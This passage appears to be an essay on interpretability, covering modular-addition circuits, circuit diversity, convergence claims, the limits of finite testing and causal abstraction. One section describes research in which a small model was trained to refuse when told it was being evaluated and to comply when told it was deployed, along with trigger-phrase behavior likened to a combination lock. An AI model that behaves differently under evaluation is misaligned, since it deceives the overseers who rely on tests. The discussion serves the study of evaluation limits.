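The two networks give the same answers but different logits, so their input-output functions differ if probabilities count as part of the output. Someone who sees only the most likely answer can't tell the networks apart, but someone who also sees its margin over the other answers may be able to.

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They take the logit of the correct answer for all 3,481 pairs and group the pairs by a − b. They average the standard deviation within the groups and divide it by the standard deviation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, as the Pizza formula implies, the result is 0. If the logit does not depend on a − b, the result is close to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The calculation uses only output logits. Log-probabilities would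 work nearly as well, because each circle's contribution to the gap between the correct answer and any wrong one contains the same factor.

Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, requires the weights. It compares a logit's response to a small change in the embedding of a with its response to a small change in the embedding of b. A network that begins by averaging the two embeddings should respond the same way to both changes. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The average cosine similarity between the two responses was 99.37 percent in the Pizza network and 33.36 percent in the Clock network.

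Zhong and colleagues also edited the embeddings to keep one circle at a time. On the circle with k = 17, the Pizza formula explained 99.18 percent of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, and the Clock formula explained 75.41 percent. With a single circle, the Pizza network was right on 32.8 percent of pairs, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, while the Clock network reached 100 percent.

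The Clock formula did less well in one respect, because it gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, whereas the Clock network's logits varied with a + b after the edit. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network carries out the final comparison imperfectly. They may be right, but they did not test this separately, and it is the kind of auxiliary assumption Duhem had in mind.

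Zhong and colleagues tested what decides between the algorithms by training networks whose attention blended learned and constant weights. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share. Some networks appeared to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Many fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work. Ruling out the Clock therefore does not show that a network uses the Pizza algorithm.

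### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different mechanisms

Two later papers dispute how much these networks differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds carry out one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under that theorem, if no two of several divisors share a factor, the remainders they leave identify any whole number smaller than their product. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the output is the number that the groups together support most strongly. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use as divisors, so the neurons instead respond to sets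 of numbers that lie close together on their group's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets.

They support this with Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and networks without attention. In the first layer of each, the input to most neurons was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. Over a wide range of training settings, they could replace neurons with fitted waves and keep full accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of wave frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

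This account allows for Clock and Pizza circuits. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, one using a linked list and the other a queue. They count these as one algorithm with two implementations.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and plotted the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons for every pair (a, b). The Clock formula predicts a circle, because it puts every pair at distance 1 from the center. Both networks instead produced a filled disc, the shape that midpoints make. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair activated each neuron most. With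 both constant and learned attention, these pairs were concentrated where a is close to b. The distance between the two distributions was 0.034 on a standard statistical measure, whereas both were 0.17 or more from the distribution for a network that receives the two embeddings side by side.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also have a theorem that excludes the Clock, but it assumes that each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. A network that multiplied the two inputs before that layer would violate the assumption. Their argument therefore rests mostly on measurements, and not all of these support it. In networks with learned attention, they found a few first-layer neurons that responded to a + b, and they concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. When they recomputed the two measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* over all inputs and candidate answers, the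 scores of the two architectures overlapped, and neither measure always separated them. But in their own tables they still rate the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong and the difference in distance irrelevance as moderate. The overlap is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Zhong and colleagues designed the measures to sort networks by algorithm, and a network with learned attention can learn the Pizza algorithm.

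Whether these networks use one mechanism or two depends on the level of description. They all appear to narrow down the answer with several frequencies, so at that level they share a mechanism. They seem to differ in how they combine a and b, because learned attention seems to add some multiplication that constant attention cannot, though perhaps much less than the pure Clock algorithm requires. The claim that a network "adds numbers using circles" is consistent with either account, but it leaves out the combining step, which determines the pairs on which the network is least confident. The claim that a network multiplies coordinates is more specific and easier to get wrong, and the output logits provide evidence about whether it is right.

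### Circuits of different sizes at equal accuracy

Modular addition is a toy problem, and the dispute over it concerns networks with different architectures. He and colleagues, whose matched recurrent and feed-forward networks show that behavior doesn't always reveal mechanism, also compared networks that differ much less. They measured circuit size with *interchange interventions*, which replace some of a network's activations with the values they take on another input, the donor. If the replaced parts carry the relevant information, the network should give the answer that fits the donor. The circuit size is the smallest number of parts whose replacement produces this answer more than a chosen share of the time, usually 90 percent.

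Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, learned to track the parity of six-bit sequences with 100 percent accuracy. Circuit size was measured by letting a network read three bits, replacing the values of some hidden units with the values they took after a different three bits, and then letting it read the rest. The smallest sufficient set of replaced units had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

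They ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and on five models with the same architecture. The five shared a training recipe and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears once. The donor sentence repeated the other name. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 percent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, and each of the other five needed two.

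A threshold can exaggerate small differences. At 90 percent the five models look alike, but at 95 percent two need three heads and the other three still need two. In one model, the number of heads needed at 95 percent went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. The gap between GPT-2 small and the rest is too large to be a threshold effect. Its best pair of heads succeeded 46.6 percent of the time, compared with at least 90.5 percent for the best pair in each of the others. But GPT-2 small also had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the seed alone.

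The five networks show signs of a common plan, since in each the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. A head's number within its layer is as arbitrary as a hidden unit's, so a claim such as "head 4 of layer 8 carries the name" could be true of one network and false of another even if both follow the same plan.

He and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a family of models with published weights, on recalling countries' capitals. The versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters were at least 99.9 percent accurate. Two heads carried the answer in the 1.5-billion version, and three did in each of the other two. The researchers searched all the heads in each model and kept the chance of wrongly asserting each bound to at most 5 percent. The results show that equally accurate models can divide the same job differently, but not that their algorithms differ, since three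 heads in one model might share a computation that two perform in another.

### Different circuits for variants of one task

Anyone who claims that a model does a task in a certain way also assumes that it handles all examples of the task alike. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption within single models, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied four tasks: the two-name sentences, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in a particular box. They wrote 32 variants that kept each task the same but changed its complexity, wording or subject matter, for example by using three people instead of two.

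For each variant, the researchers found a circuit made of the 5 percent of connections that mattered most. They scored it by how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived when they replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a different prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than having no circuit. They then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well as the circuit found on that variant, allowing for noise.

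Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. By contrast, circuits for sequence completion transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms, but even their circuits typically shared many connections. Their median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Where only one direction worked, one variant's circuit may contain the other's, or the two may partly overlap. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The circuits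 also depend on an approximate method for ranking connections and on the 5 percent cutoff.

Rai and colleagues also showed that researchers can overlook such differences even with full access. They ran the same procedure on Llama with an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts, and found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The addition circuit alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit can therefore score high on a set of prompts by combining two mechanisms that each handle part of the set. A developer's account of how a model recalls capitals could be right for prompts like the Dallas one and wrong for the same question in another form.

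### The argument that networks converge

Some researchers expect this diversity to shrink as tasks get harder. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call their version of this idea the contravariance principle. An easy task has many solutions, so two systems that solve it may have little in common. Each added requirement rules out some solutions, so two systems that solve a hard task are more likely to have found similar ones. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued for the related Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even between networks trained on images and those trained on text. They attribute this to the networks all learning about the same world.

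If the argument holds at the level of circuits, it would help outsiders considerably. For example, if every network that can answer a wide range of questions like the Dallas one had to use two steps, then correct answers across that range would imply that a network uses two steps.

The evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes from comparing which inputs different networks treat as similar. Huh and colleagues found that networks' agreement on this tends to rise with capability across vision and language models. Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that greater depth or width can by itself inflate the similarity scores, so part of the rise may be an artifact. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this as a reason to suspect that some of the reported agreement is spurious correlation. It favors the more modest hypothesis that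 different models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models still represent the relations between inputs similarly after calibration, and that this similarity generally grows with a model's capacity. The similarity weakens substantially when the comparison also requires the actual distances to match. Larger models may therefore converge on which inputs resemble each other without converging on a detailed geometry.

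Representations are also only part of a mechanism. The Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers on circles, so comparing their embeddings would suggest that they are alike, but the dispute is over what the networks do with those embeddings. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) likewise found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters were similar mainly in the layers that process the input, and not in the computations that turn it into a decision. Models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were, so much of the resemblance must come from the shared architecture. Similarity was also greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Similarity scores on hard problems are therefore poor evidence for Cao and Yamins's argument, though they don't refute it, because it concerns systems that succeed.

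Their argument is a reason not to generalize from modular addition, an easy task that permits many solutions. A large language model has to solve many tasks with one set of weights, which may restrict it far more than adding two numbers modulo 59 restricts a small transformer. But claims about circuits usually concern narrow behaviors, such as naming a state capital or repeating a name. Each of these is easy by itself, so the difficulty of doing every task with one set of weights doesn't necessarily determine how a model does any one of them. The Qwen2.5 models are consistent with this. They come from one family and are all nearly perfect at recalling capitals, yet they use different numbers of heads. To infer the Texas step from the answer "Austin", an outsider would need evidence that capable models converge on the steps between question and answer, and most of the convergence researchers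 have measured so far is in how models represent the question.

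## What a finite set of test prompts can miss

Researchers could check a modular-addition network on every possible input, but nobody can do this for a language model, so even its input-output function is uncertain. Testing most inputs can still leave many functions possible. For example, a yes-or-no function of ten bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. If a tester tries 1,000 of them and every answer matches the claimed function, each of the other 24 inputs could still have either answer. The results therefore fit 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, functions, including the claimed one.

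Of all the yes/no functions that match the first 1,000 test answers, half answer yes to any given untested input and half answer no. A tester with no reason to prefer some of these functions to others therefore learns nothing about the 1,001st answer from the first 1,000. To predict it, they need an assumption about what kind of function they are testing.

Machines with memory make the problem worse, because they can read strings of any length. Edward F. Moore proved in 1956 that for any finite-state machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would give the same results but that a further experiment could distinguish from the original. For example, a machine that counts the bits it reads could compute parity correctly for the first 100 bits and incorrectly after that, so it would pass a test on every string of up to 100 bits. The four-state parity counter described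 earlier is different, because no experiment can distinguish it from the two-state one.

Moore also described machines that work like combination locks. A lock with a six-digit combination needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. There are a million possible combinations, and a tester who doesn't know the right one may have to try nearly all of them. A language model that changes its behavior when a particular phrase appears in the prompt would be hard to test for the same reason.

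### Complete tests under a limit on states

The machine that fails after 100 bits needs about 200 states, whereas the parity automaton needs two. If the tester knows that the machine has at most two states, three short strings are enough to show that it computes parity on every string.

Suppose the machine reports the running parity after each bit. The tester sends 00, 100 and 110, restarting the machine before each string, and gets "even, even", "odd, odd, odd" and "odd, even, even". A restarted machine answers "even" to a 0, but after reading a 1 it answers "odd" to a 0, so these are two different states. By assumption there are no others, so the tester can identify the current state by sending a 0. Each state can read a 0 or a 1, which makes four transitions, and each transition is followed by a 0 in at least one of the strings. The tester therefore learns where all four lead, and they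 match those of the parity automaton.

These tests are no longer enough if the machine may have three states. After 11, it could move to a third state that responds correctly to a 0 but wrongly to a 1. The string 111 would expose the error, but the tester didn't send that string.

In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently found the W-method, a general procedure for building complete test suites. The tester starts with input sequences that reach every state of the claimed machine. They follow each of these with every possible input sequence up to a length one more than the number of extra states allowed, then append sequences whose outputs tell the claimed machine's states apart. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an upper bound of n² · p^(m−n+1) tests, where n is the number of states in the claimed machine, m is the maximum number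 in the tested machine, and p is the number of input symbols. For a claimed machine with two states, the bound is 4 · p^(m−1), which grows by a factor of p with each additional state allowed in the tested machine.

| Extra states allowed | Tests with 2 input symbols | Tests with 100,000 input symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 400,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 40 billion |
| 10 | 8,192 | 4 × 10⁵⁵ |

The last column uses a vocabulary about the size of a language model's. The exponential growth comes from trying every sequence of a given length, which *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes as unavoidable. This is because a machine with enough extra states could contain a combination lock, and any sequence the tester leaves out might be the combination.

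Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, also point out that a tester who can't look inside a machine usually has no sensible way to justify a small limit on its number of states, since each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double that number. They propose assuming instead that every state can be reached by one of a chosen set of input sequences followed by at most k further inputs. The number of states this allows grows exponentially with k. They prove that two established ways of building tests, the Wp and HSI methods, remain complete under this assumption, while three other well-known methods are not always complete. The new assumption is much easier to believe than a small limit on states, but it excludes a lock that can't be opened within k inputs after any of the chosen sequences.

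### What could limit a neural network

A neural network's size also limits which functions it can compute, but the limit is too loose to be useful here. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Many of them compute the same function, but the count alone doesn't rule out a model that matches the claimed function on a few thousand prompts and differs from it elsewhere. To rule that out, a tester needs more specific knowledge, such as that the architecture cannot represent such a function or that training would not have produced it.

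In an early test of the second idea, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

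The copies did almost equally well on the standard test of 9,815 examples, with accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to detect models that judge by shared words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of these sentences, so most of the spread came from the sixth.

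*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the copies that did better on this category as using syntactic features, and the others as using a strategy close to ignoring word order. That makes it a case of two mechanisms behind one test score, although a top score of 66 percent is weak evidence that any copy had learned the grammar. Two copies agreed on 93.1 percent of the standard test's examples on average, so comparing individual answers would have revealed differences that the overall scores hid, but it would not have shown which copies ignored word order.

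McCoy and colleagues suspected that neural networks have such weak built-in biases that training favors many solutions equally. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied these biases in 270 small transformers that learned to classify strings of parentheses. Every string in the training data either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, or did neither. A network could classify all of these strings correctly by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each symbol but closes a parenthesis before opening it.

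Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings like "())(" most of them followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, but a small third group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These networks can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues think that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. If so, no number of ordinary strings would have revealed it.

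No one-layer network in this experiment learned the nesting rule, so a tester who knew that a network had one layer could rule that mechanism out. Networks with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made the networks more consistent in which rule they learned, but it favored nesting in two-layer networks and counting in networks with one or three layers. A tester therefore could not have predicted the rule just from knowing that training favors simple solutions, since which rule is simpler seems to depend on the network.

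Li and colleagues could partly make up for the missing strings by inspecting the networks' attention heads. Some heads treated positions that violated the nesting rule differently from other positions, and networks with heads that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the separating strings. But when the researchers forced all attention to be uniform, the networks with one common type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely than before, so heads of that type were a good sign that a network followed the rule even though they made it follow the rule less closely.

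A difference can also stay hidden until a model receives more training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Only the random seed differed between training runs, and the final losses were within 5 percent of each other. Yang and Park then trained each network on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each training example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On test examples that mixed the two groups, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, while the median on unmixed examples was 0.89.

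Yang and Park also tried to pass the ability from one network to two that lacked it. When they trained the weak networks to imitate the strong one's output probabilities on ordinary text, agreement on the most likely next token rose from 0.81 to about 0.84, but accuracy on mixed examples stayed at about 0.07. When they trained the weak networks to imitate the strong one's activations in the fifth layer, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. The experiment shows that networks can come to agree more closely on ordinary text without sharing an internal representation that matters later. It doesn't show that outputs lack the relevant information, because the imitation of outputs was imperfect and covered only ordinary text.

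Results on larger language models look more reassuring. Across the fifty pretraining runs in *PolyPythias* (2025), models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks regardless of random seed, except for two whose training loss had spiked. But the BERT copies also agreed on a standard benchmark. A state limit rules out every machine above a certain size, whereas the known tendencies of training only make some functions more likely than others. Researchers have also measured those tendencies mostly on inputs like the training data.

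### Models that behave alike under every test

Developers also rely on finite tests to judge whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they intend. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal account of what such tests leave open. A test protocol E can produce a finite set of interaction histories, H_E, where a history is a sequence of prompts and responses. A hypothesis θ about the model determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), the probability of response a after history h. The extra variable z is anything the model can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as the wording of its instructions. The theorem has three assumptions:

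1. The tester observes behavior only on histories in H_E.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that agree on every history in H_E and differ on some history outside it.

The proof compares the probability of each tested history under the two hypotheses. Each turn multiplies this probability by the chance that the protocol sends the prompt and the chance that the model gives the response. The prompt's chance is the same under θ and θ′ because the prompts come from the tester, and the response's chance is the same by the third assumption. Averaging over z doesn't change this, because the policies agree for every value of z that occurs during testing. Each history is therefore equally probable under both hypotheses, and so is any score computed from the histories. No rule that uses only these results can do better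 than guessing between θ and θ′.

The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, because it assumes that the indistinguishable pair exists. The proof never uses the second assumption, since it would work equally well with two policies that ignore z but differ on an untested prompt. The theorem in effect applies Moore's point to alignment, except that Moore proved that the rival exists and Santos-Grueiro assumes it. Santos-Grueiro does call the result conditional, not a universal impossibility. The theorem does not settle whether training would produce a model like θ′, which is an empirical question.

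The second assumption matters in practice because it allows a model to answer the same question differently for a tester and for a user. If a model recognizes tests, its test answers may not represent its behavior in use. Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. It did so on every held-out prompt.

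This showed that such a model can exist, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The trained behavior was also fragile because the model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the general idea of a test. With reworded instructions, it gave the intended label in 15.9 percent of 2,880 trials and neither label in two thirds of them.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behavior in tests can differ from behavior in use:

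V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

V is the most that the probability of any set of responses can differ between testing and deployment. I(Z; R) measures how much information the model's observations, Z, carry about R, whether the model is being tested or deployed. If I(Z; R) is 0.005, V is at most 0.1, so a response that the model gives 20 percent of the time in tests must occur between 10 and 30 percent of the time in deployment. Once I(Z; R) reaches 0.5, the bound on V is 1, which rules nothing out. Z includes the topic and style of the prompts, so a benchmark whose questions look nothing like users' questions can have a high I(Z; R) even if it never mentions a test.

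### What random sampling bounds

If the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that users send, and the model sees them in the same form, I is zero. Such sampling supports a strong reply to the arguments from counting and indistinguishability, because it lets a tester bound the rate of ordinary errors without assuming anything about the model's architecture or training. If a model fails on a fraction p of users' prompts, the chance that it passes n independent random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. A tester who sees no failures in that many prompts can therefore be 95 percent confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

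The ten-bit function shows why this is compatible with the counting argument. All 16,777,216 remaining functions agree with the claimed one on at least 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs. If every input is equally common in use, each is wrong at most 24 times in 1,024, or about 2.3 percent of the time. The tester can therefore know that the function is nearly always right without knowing which one it is.

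The bound applies to the average failure rate over the prompts a model receives, and an average can hide important failures. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day could meet the limit of one in a thousand and still fail almost 100,000 times a day. If a failure occurs on one prompt in a million, 3,000 random prompts have only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Someone trying to make the model fail will not choose prompts at random, so a low average rate offers little protection against a failure that only a specific input triggers.

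The bound also stops applying when the kind of input changes. The 9,815 standard examples are enough to estimate a BERT copy's accuracy on that kind of data to within about 0.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66 percent across copies. An outsider testing a closed model is in a worse position, because only the provider has the prompts that other people send, and neither public benchmarks nor the outsider's own prompts are random samples of them.

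A claim about mechanism fails on a prompt when the model's output differs from what the claimed mechanism predicts. Random sampling can show that such failures are rare in ordinary use, which measures behavioral faithfulness, but it does not bound the probability that the claim is wrong. For example, a model might answer questions about state capitals by identifying the state and then its capital, or by recalling a memorized pair. Both methods may give the same answer to most of the questions people actually ask. If so, the answers to 3,000 random questions could all match the two-step account, even if hardly any of those questions would have had a different answer under memorization.

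## What causal abstraction requires beyond matching outputs

The claim that a model finds the state before the capital implies that changing the state inside the network, while leaving the rest alone, would change the answer to the new state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by replacing Texas with California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The theory of causal abstraction, which computer scientists and philosophers have developed since about 2017, uses this kind of test to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm.

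### Causal models, interventions and the matching condition

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Running the model means starting from the inputs and applying the rules until every variable has a value. A neural network fits this definition, with activations as the variables and the weights and ReLU functions as the rules. An algorithm fits it too. In the two-step account of the Dallas prompt, for example, the variables are the city, the state and the capital.

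An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a constant. Variables that depend on it may then change, but the variables it depends on stay the same. For example, setting the state to California changes the capital to Sacramento but leaves the city as Dallas.

Comparing a network N with a simpler algorithm H takes two translations. A function τ turns a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every variable, into a complete state of the algorithm. A function ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

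τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a chosen set, where N_i is the network after the intervention and Run gives the state it ends up in. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

If the set of interventions includes only those on inputs, which an outsider makes by sending a prompt, the condition reduces to equal outputs. It then requires τ to turn the network's state on each input x into the algorithm's state on x. The inputs match automatically. The intermediate values can always be made to match, because the network's state includes x and τ can compute the algorithm's intermediate values from x. Only the outputs can fail to match, so every algorithm that computes the network's function satisfies the condition. For example, Euclid's method and the method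 of counting down would both be abstractions of any network that finds greatest common divisors correctly.

One could also require τ to read each intermediate value from particular activations. That would make the condition harder to meet, but an outsider could not check the added requirement without seeing the activations.

### Two circuits that judge pairs alike

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the difference with a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical shapes matches a pair of identical faces, and a pair of different shapes matches a pair of different faces.

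A circuit for this task takes four bits, A1 to A4. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The *pairwise* circuit uses three of these gates:

B1 = XNOR(A1, A2), B2 = XNOR(A3, A4), output = XNOR(B1, B2).

The *copying* circuit has the same gate for its first intermediate variable, D1 = XNOR(A1, A2). But its second intermediate variable, D2, computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and the output copies D2. The circuits agree on all sixteen inputs, so no input can tell them apart. Setting the first intermediate variable to 0 on the input 1, 1, 1, 1 does:

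| Circuit | Intervention | First intermediate variable | Second intermediate variable | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise | Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copying | Set D1 to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Observing D1 would show that it perfectly records whether the first pair matches, but only an intervention shows that the copying circuit never uses this record.

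However, D1 and D2 together contain all the information in the pairwise circuit, because XNOR(D1, D2) always equals B2. Geiger and colleagues use this to translate the copying circuit into the pairwise one. In their translation, setting B1 to 0 corresponds to setting D1 to 0 and also giving D2 a new rule, under which it is 1 exactly when A3 and A4 differ. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1 the output then becomes 0, as in the pairwise circuit. Whether the copying circuit implements the pairwise algorithm therefore depends on which operations count as interventions. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that it does, in a minimal sense, but they acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really, which they trace to our standards for a good explanation.

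### Finding an algorithm's variables in a network

Geiger and colleagues also describe a ReLU network that implements the pairwise algorithm in a readable way. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These units are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so τ can determine B1 from whether they are equal. On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, both units are 0. If a researcher sets them to 1 and 0, their values when the first pair is 1, 0, the network classifies the two relations as different, just as the pairwise algorithm does when B1 is 0.

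Trained networks are seldom this tidy. In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues looked for the pairwise algorithm in a trained network and found no groups of individual units that could stand for B1 and B2. After rotating a layer's activation space, they did find a match, in which each variable corresponded to particular directions in that space.

A rotation like this is one kind of *alignment map*, a one-to-one function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. In an interchange intervention, a researcher applies the map to the activations on one input, replaces the coordinates for one variable with their values on another input, undoes the map, and runs the rest of the network. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding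 swap. Distributed alignment search finds the map by adjusting it to make these outputs match as often as possible.

### How many explanations fit one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether a developer who can do all this can identify a network's mechanism when outsiders can't. They used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

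They first searched for circuits by going through every subnetwork, deleting everything outside it, and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. Eighty-five subnetworks did so perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read every unit as a logic gate so that the gates together computed XOR. A single unit can allow several readings. For example, a unit that adds its two inputs outputs 0 on 00, 1 on 01 and 10, and 2 on 11. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the unit is an OR gate, and if only activations above 1.5 count, it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount, because the method didn't allow one gate to be spread over several units.

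Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and searched for it in the network. XOR has many formulas with different intermediate steps, such as "p or q, but not both" and "p without q, or q without p". They counted 56 formulas simple enough for a network of this depth and tested two of them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm and excluding those that only narrowed another mapping. By this standard, the network carries out both algorithms, each in several places.

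As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because at these sizes the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

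Méloux and colleagues kept the hidden layers at three units and trained networks to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and did not change significantly after that. This fits Cao and Yamins's argument that added requirements rule out solutions. Large language models perform very many tasks but are also very wide, and these two properties should have opposite effects on the number of explanations. The experiments on small networks don't show which effect would be larger.

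Nobody can repeat the full count on a large network. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the model has 144 heads, and each additional head doubles the number of subsets. Méloux et al. partially counted the circuits in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 in the last few layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one working circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

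### Redundant pathways

Some of this variety comes from how researchers test circuits, as a small example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Deleting either node alone leaves every output correct, so {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass a test that only compares outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied.

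Intervening on single nodes distinguishes the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. If X is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because B is 1, but the circuit {A} outputs 0. Setting B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way. Only {A, B} matches the full network's output after every single-node intervention.

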